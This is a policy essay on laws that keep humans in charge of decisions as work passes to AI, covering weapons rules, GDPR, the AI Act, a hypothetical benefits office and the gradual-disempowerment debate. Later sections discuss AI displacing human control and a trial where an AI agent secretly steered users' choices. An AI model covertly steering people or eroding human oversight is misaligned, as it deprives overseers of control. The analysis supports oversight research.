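The United States does require a person in the loop for nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the government to keeping one for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The defence act for 2025 added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out such a decision. A month earlier, in November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people should keep control of the decision. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the nuclear rule names the moment at which a human must act. It covers the information behind a decision as well as the launch, whereas the directive does not cover targeting software. A framework accompanying Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had prohibited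 using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions, but NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". The statement in the 2025 act does not depend on the memorandum, but it is weaker than a prohibition. Keeping the human is also much easier for nuclear weapons, since a president decides on a launch once, if ever, while an air defence crew may face 60 decisions in two minutes.

### Flexibility or binding rules

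The military case for a flexible standard starts from that difference in tempo. A rule strict enough for planned bombing would be fatal to a ship under missile attack and useless where jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, as it now routinely does in Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones whose operators selected the targets on screen and whose software could finish the attack if the signal failed. The Straits Times cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, and an army that has to approve every shot by radio will lose to one that does not. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said when he announced the new command.

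Defenders can add that autonomy may spare civilians, because a drone that loses its signal but can still recognise its target may be safer than one that crashes wherever it is. They can also argue that a treaty would bind only the countries that obey treaties. Compliance would be hard to inspect, since the Altius looks the same whether or not it waits for an operator.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons, though it accepted that the department was serious about having a process. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the revision seemed designed to make deployment easier. Critics want a binding international rule instead. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states ban autonomous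 weapons that target people and those whose effects are too unpredictable. The United Nations proposed a treaty by 2026, but governments still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

The argument from speed is strong for defence against missiles and drones, which the directive already exempts from senior review. It is much weaker for attacks on people, where there is often more time and a mistake does more harm. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have covered the Patriot batteries or the Harpy. The objection about inspection is more serious, but militaries already accept rules that no inspector can monitor in the field, such as those on the treatment of prisoners, and enforce them through training and courts-martial.

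The critics have the stronger argument about who should write the rules. The directive's procedure is careful, and its requirement to compare a modified weapon with the approved one is better than anything in the AI Act's provisions on oversight. Yet the officials who approve a weapon, the official who can waive their approval and the official who can rewrite the policy all answer to the same secretary, who is under a presidential order to speed things up. Fixing that much would not require a treaty. Congress could write the two reviews into law, keep a waiver with a time limit, and extend the reviews to software that nominates targets. Commanders would still be free to decide how much judgment a particular engagement needs.

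## How the limits fare when authority passes in small steps

The Pentagon requires new approval for a weapon that has changed too much from the version its officials approved. Few of the other limits include such a check, but a limit without one can still stop a gradual handover if it applies to the resulting arrangement. The table gives the answers to the six questions for each limit, as the law stood in early December 2026.

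| Limit | Whom it binds | Which decisions | What a person must do | Main exceptions | Who enforces it | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nondelegation doctrine (US) | Congress | Grants of lawmaking power | Supply an intelligible principle | None, but the test is easy to pass | Courts | Supreme Court |
| Due process (US) | Federal and state governments | Taking someone's liberty or property | Give notice and a fair hearing | Judges weigh the cost | The person affected, in court | The courts |
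| Memorandum M-25-21 (US) | Federal agencies | High-impact uses of AI | Oversee; review a bad result where appropriate | Waivers, pilots, national security | The executive itself | The President's budget office |
| Article 22, GDPR (EU) | Companies and public bodies | Significant decisions by software alone | Take a real part, or step in on request | Contract, statute, consent | Regulators and courts | EU legislators |
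| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Providers and deployers | High-risk uses, from December 2027 | Be able to understand, override and stop | Minor tasks, military use | National authorities | EU legislators |
| Section 35a (Germany) | Public authorities | Individual administrative acts | Use any discretion personally | Looser tax and social law | Courts | The Bundestag |
| 2018 ruling (France) | Public authorities | Individual decisions by algorithm alone | Set the criteria in advance and explain them | None for self-revising algorithms | Courts | Parliament, within constitutional limits |
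| SB 1120 (California) | Health insurers | Refusing, delaying or changing care | Read the patient's file and decide, as a clinician | Plans that employers fund | State regulators | State legislature |
| SB 947 (California, from July 2027) | Employers | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the software's output | Union waivers | Labor Commissioner, prosecutors | State legislature |
| 2026 ruling (Albania) | Public officials | Powers the law gives an official | Keep the power and answer for its use | None stated | Courts, if someone has standing | A later court |
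| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Defense Department | Autonomous weapons | Approve the type of weapon twice | Defensive systems, urgent need | The department itself | Its Deputy Secretary |

The two American constitutional rules are among the hardest to relax, but neither clearly requires a person to judge individual cases. California's insurance law requires the most from the reviewer, but the state legislature could repeal it in one session. The French ruling comes closest to being both demanding and hard to change.

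### One benefits office, six steps

Suppose an unemployment office decides 600,000 claims a year, or about 2,700 each working day. At 25 minutes a claim, a caseworker decides 18 a day, so the office needs about 150 caseworkers. One such office is in a US state and another is in an EU country, and both hand over their work to software in the same order. Assume that the software reaches the market after the AI Act's duties begin in December 2027, so that the Act applies, and that the other rules stay as they are.

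At first, a caseworker decides the claim and types a few notes, and the software only turns them into a letter. In the United States, the relevant limit is the due process rule on notice, because a claimant can't answer the real reason for a refusal if the software invents a different one. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, since a person made the decision. The AI Act's strict duties probably don't apply either, because the provider can claim the exemption for improving work that a person has already finished.

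Then the software starts to recommend outcomes. None of the American limits in the table prevents this, and after *Loomis* the office could defend even a secret score as one factor among several. The European office must do much more, because the software is high-risk whoever signs the decision, and the AI Act's duties for deployers apply in full. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply as long as the caseworkers weigh the evidence themselves.

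A backlog builds up, and managers ask each caseworker to confirm 300 recommendations a day. That leaves 90 seconds per recommendation, and ten caseworkers can now do the work of 150. Little has changed under American law, because an official still decides on the basis of advice. Justice Kagan was discussing a private company's figures when she called the rate of approval irrelevant, but the office's lawyers would surely cite her.

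After the SCHUFA and Uber rulings, the European office would now probably have to prove that its caseworkers had a real influence on the results. If it could not, it would need a statute that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants. Section 35a, however, would not stop a German office, because an official still confirms every result.

In the next step, the software grants 400,000 claims a year by itself. Due process protects people from losing something, so it doesn't apply here, and nobody who received the money will sue. Article 22 does apply, because a grant also has legal effect, so the European office still needs its statute. The AI Act allows the arrangement if someone can monitor the software and stop it.

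Automatic approval also affects the other 200,000 claims. Caseworkers now know that every file they receive is one the software did not approve, which amounts to an unwritten recommendation to refuse. The office could hide this signal by mixing in some claims that the software would have approved, but no rule in the table clearly requires it to.

Later the software refuses 150,000 claims a year and leaves the 50,000 hardest to caseworkers. Due process would probably not stop the American office from doing this if its notices and hearings were in order. In the EU the outcome depends on the national statute. French law would require criteria set in advance, while Germany's social law would probably let the software refuse routine claims.

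Finally, the software proposes the eligibility rules, such as how many weeks of work a claimant needs. Article 22 no longer applies, because a general rule is not a decision about an individual. The AI Act's list covers software that assesses whether a person qualifies for a benefit, but it does not clearly cover software that helps write the conditions. In both places an official or a legislature still has to adopt the rule. France's safeguard also weakens, because officials can set the criteria in advance by approving the software's suggestions.

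American law offers more here. State law may require the office to publish the proposal, as the Arkansas home-care case shows, and a federal agency would have to give defensible reasons. State courts also take nondelegation more seriously than federal courts do. According to I-CONnect's *U.S. Federal and State Nondelegation Doctrines in Comparative Perspective*, the highest court in Massachusetts asks whether the legislature has handed over fundamental policy choices, whether it gave enough guidance, and whether safeguards limit the agency's discretion. Because these questions concern what the legislature gave the agency, an agency that adopts a model's proposals under a well-drafted statute would probably pass.

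A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes how this could lead to a language model picking the area to regulate, choosing the rule, writing the justification and rebutting the public's comments while officials barely review its work. Public comment does little to constrain an agency if nobody there reads the comments.

### Nobody has to count the total

Once the software refuses claims on its own, a person judges 50,000 of the office's 600,000 claims, or about 8%. None of the limits in the table depends on that share. Judges apply the nondelegation doctrine to one statute at a time, and in the FCC case the Supreme Court declined to find two lawful delegations unlawful in combination. Article 22 applies to individual decisions and the AI Act to individual systems, although the Commission would treat modules that work together as a single system.

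Two American rules come closer to addressing gradual transfers of authority. The Pentagon compares a modified weapon with the approved one, and federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites the latest count of 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. But a tool that tidies up letters and a tool that refuses 150,000 claims a year would each add one to that total.

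### What a signature is worth

In most of these systems, having a formal human decision-maker does much to satisfy the law. A May 2026 ruling shows that this person's signature can also count against the government.

In 2025 two members of DOGE, the cost-cutting group, went to the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal body that funds museums, films and research. Ascher (2026) recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that they fed ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that hoped to be inclusive, and a documentary about the Colfax massacre on the ground that the event had affected Black civil rights. The agency's acting head cancelled some 1,400 grants worth more than $100 million, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's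 *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional, and permanently barred the government from giving them effect. The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers were only context. She replied that DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

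American officials who rubber-stamp a machine's output may therefore have to answer for its reasons as if they had written them. This helps people when the reason is unconstitutional, but does much less for a claimant refused because the software misread a payslip. The plaintiffs could also show the judge the exchange with the chatbot, and Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, notes that litigants rarely get evidence that blunt. If DOGE had used a model that returned only a score for each grant, they would have had much less to show.

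SCHUFA is a better precedent for the claimant with the payslip, because the Court of Justice looked at how far the person relied on the score, regardless of why. But the ruling applies only to Article 22, and national statutes can exempt public agencies from that article.

Laws that reserve a decision for a person are the other exception. Suppose a state copied California's insurance law and required a caseworker to read the claimant's file before any refusal. The office could keep its drafting software and automatic grants, but any refusal that the software issued alone, or that a caseworker signed without reading the file, would break the law, however gradually the practice had developed. The experiments on reviewers suggest that many wrong refusals would still get through. The law also would not affect software that proposes eligibility rules.

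### Loosening the rules and repairing the harm

The EU postponed the AI Act's main duties days before they were due to start, and the UK Parliament replaced Article 22 with a single statute. A European benefits office may not need a change in EU law, since its government can propose a national statute that authorises the automated refusals.

Loosening a limit is not always quick. The Commission's more permissive version of Article 22 was still under negotiation a year after it appeared.

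When a limit applies, it often helps people only after they have suffered the harm. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund Michigan seized, waited almost seven years for a ruling that he could seek damages. The humanities groups won faster, a year after they sued in May 2025. An office that issues 150,000 automated refusals a year and gets 4% of them wrong makes 6,000 mistakes. If one in ten of those claimants appeals and wins, 5,400 wrongful refusals stand.

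Some rules apply before harm occurs, such as the AI Act's rights assessments and the testing under M-25-21. But the assessments are still a year away, and no outsider can enforce the testing requirement.

### Do institutions need people?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues would regard most of these limits as temporary. In *Gradual Disempowerment* they argue that governments serve people partly because people vote, and perhaps even more because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, elections could continue while governments had less reason to care about the result.

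In the benefits office, for example, if a minister ordered 150 caseworkers to reject every claim from one town, some would refuse and one would probably call a newspaper. Ten caseworkers confirming 300 results a day might not notice the pattern. Software would carry out the order unless its designers had built it to flag or block such orders.

Kulveit and his colleagues propose measuring AI's share of important decisions, requiring human oversight and limiting AI's autonomy in some fields. But they expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Keeping the 140 caseworkers the office no longer needs, for example, would cost $9.8 million a year at $70,000 each. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this gradual transfer of authority.

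The fullest reply, a set of rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that ordinary people could lose influence as their work loses value, but doubts that the heads of governments and AI companies would lose theirs too. It argues that power would end up in fewer human hands unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what these leaders wanted. It estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

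The humanities grants fit this reply better than the original argument. Two staff members used a chatbot to do work that would otherwise have needed many people, any of whom might have objected. The power went to those two and their superiors, so knowing that humans were still in charge would have been little comfort to a grant-holder.

The same notes argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a good outcome, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Matthew Barnett went further in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, asking whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the aristocracy's decline during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison is weaker than it looks because aristocrats lost their privileges but remained citizens, with the same vote and courts as everyone else. After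 a general loss of human power, a claimant would need to know whether the vote and the courts still worked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance. He argues that Kulveit and his colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, whereas new technologies have usually provoked conflict that changed their course. The automated benefits cases partly support him. Michigan switched off its automatic fraud findings before any court had ruled, and the Dutch childcare scandal seems to have made civil servants warier of algorithms. But both reactions followed large, visible mistakes. An office that wrongly refuses a few thousand scattered people a year may never cause a scandal, and a system that makes very few mistakes gives people even less reason to resist.

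### Delegating on conditions

Caputo, in his 2025 paper on delegating AI governance, is more hopeful because legislatures have faced a similar problem before. Congress creates agencies that know more than it does and may drift from its aims. It keeps some control by limiting what it delegates and requiring agencies to take public comment and give reasons. Caputo would apply the same conditions to AI, and might not delegate some choices to it at all, such as setting the thresholds at which an AI system counts as critically dangerous. He calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law fits some of AI's problems badly.

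His 2026 article more specifically proposes that agencies keep a dossier on the purpose, tests and versions of each AI system they use. An update that materially changed results would count as amending the rule that the system applies, so the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Courts, which once deferred to agencies' expertise, would instead defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems.

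The rule on updates would catch changes that the other limits miss. If a vendor's new version raised the share of claims refused from 25% to 29%, the office would refuse 24,000 more people a year without any official deciding to do so. Under Caputo's rule, the office would have to justify the change in public. The rule would not catch the drop from 25 minutes a claim to 90 seconds, because the software would not have changed. An audit might, if it tested the caseworkers together with the software.

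Caputo argues that over a century, each reform made particular agency decisions easier to review, but the accumulated procedures made government as a whole harder to understand. Changing one number in the federal standard for fine-particle pollution took three years and 700,000 comments. He hopes that AI will make the records easier for agencies, courts and the public to search and question. That would help a claimant's lawyer a good deal, but the people checking the software would then depend on AI to do it.

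### Can voters take the power back?

Some people think none of this calls for a special limit, because voters who dislike the automated office can elect someone to change it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem also gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. In the United States, a recent ruling strengthens the argument about elections in one respect. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President, so a new President can redirect those agencies faster than before.

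Taking power back is still harder than giving it away. *Delegation Running Ratchet* (Diedrich, 2026) starts from a point that Justices Gorsuch and Barrett raised in the tariff case. Congress can delegate power to the President by a bare majority, which is 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate if everyone votes. A President who wants to keep the power can veto its repeal, as governors can in the states, and overriding the President's veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

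The practical obstacle may be larger than the legal one. If the American state elected a governor who promised that people would decide refusals again, the office would have ten caseworkers, all used to confirming results, and would need about 140 more. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which institutions bypass human judgement because it is expensive, and so lose some of their ability to exercise it. The paper is about a world around 2049 with far more capable AI, but a benefits office could end up in the same position with current software and a hiring freeze.

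So the argument from reversibility is sound when an agency could go back to having caseworkers decide claims. The agency can find out whether it could by having caseworkers decide 2% of claims, chosen at random, without seeing the software's output. For this office that would be 12,000 claims a year, or 5,000 hours of work, about three full-time jobs. The state would keep a small staff who knew how to decide a claim and could train others. It would also learn how often the software and the caseworkers disagreed, which it would otherwise have to guess from appeals.

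### Proposals for limits on the total

Few proposals address cumulative delegation, and most would measure it before trying to limit it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) proposes that the companies building the most advanced AI disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they make sure that the people approving those decisions form their own judgement, and every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision. The paper cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been set to favour. Some would have chosen it anyway, but the figure is a good reason to ask whether approvers form their own judgement, as well as whether they signed. A benefits agency could publish the same three things.

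In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) propose a "Non-Delegable Core" of public decisions for which a human must stay answerable, with monitoring at the aggregate level. Because they base this on accountability, the requirement would hold however capable the software becomes. Their principle therefore governs who answers for a decision, and an official can answer for 150,000 refusals without having read any of them.

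A legislature could go further and bar software from issuing more than half of an agency's refusals on its own unless the legislature votes to allow it. A gradual handover past that ceiling would then require a vote that people could debate, oppose and report in a newspaper. The office could most easily get around this ceiling by having ten caseworkers click through just enough refusals to keep the software's share at 49%, so the law would also need a test of when a person has really decided a claim.
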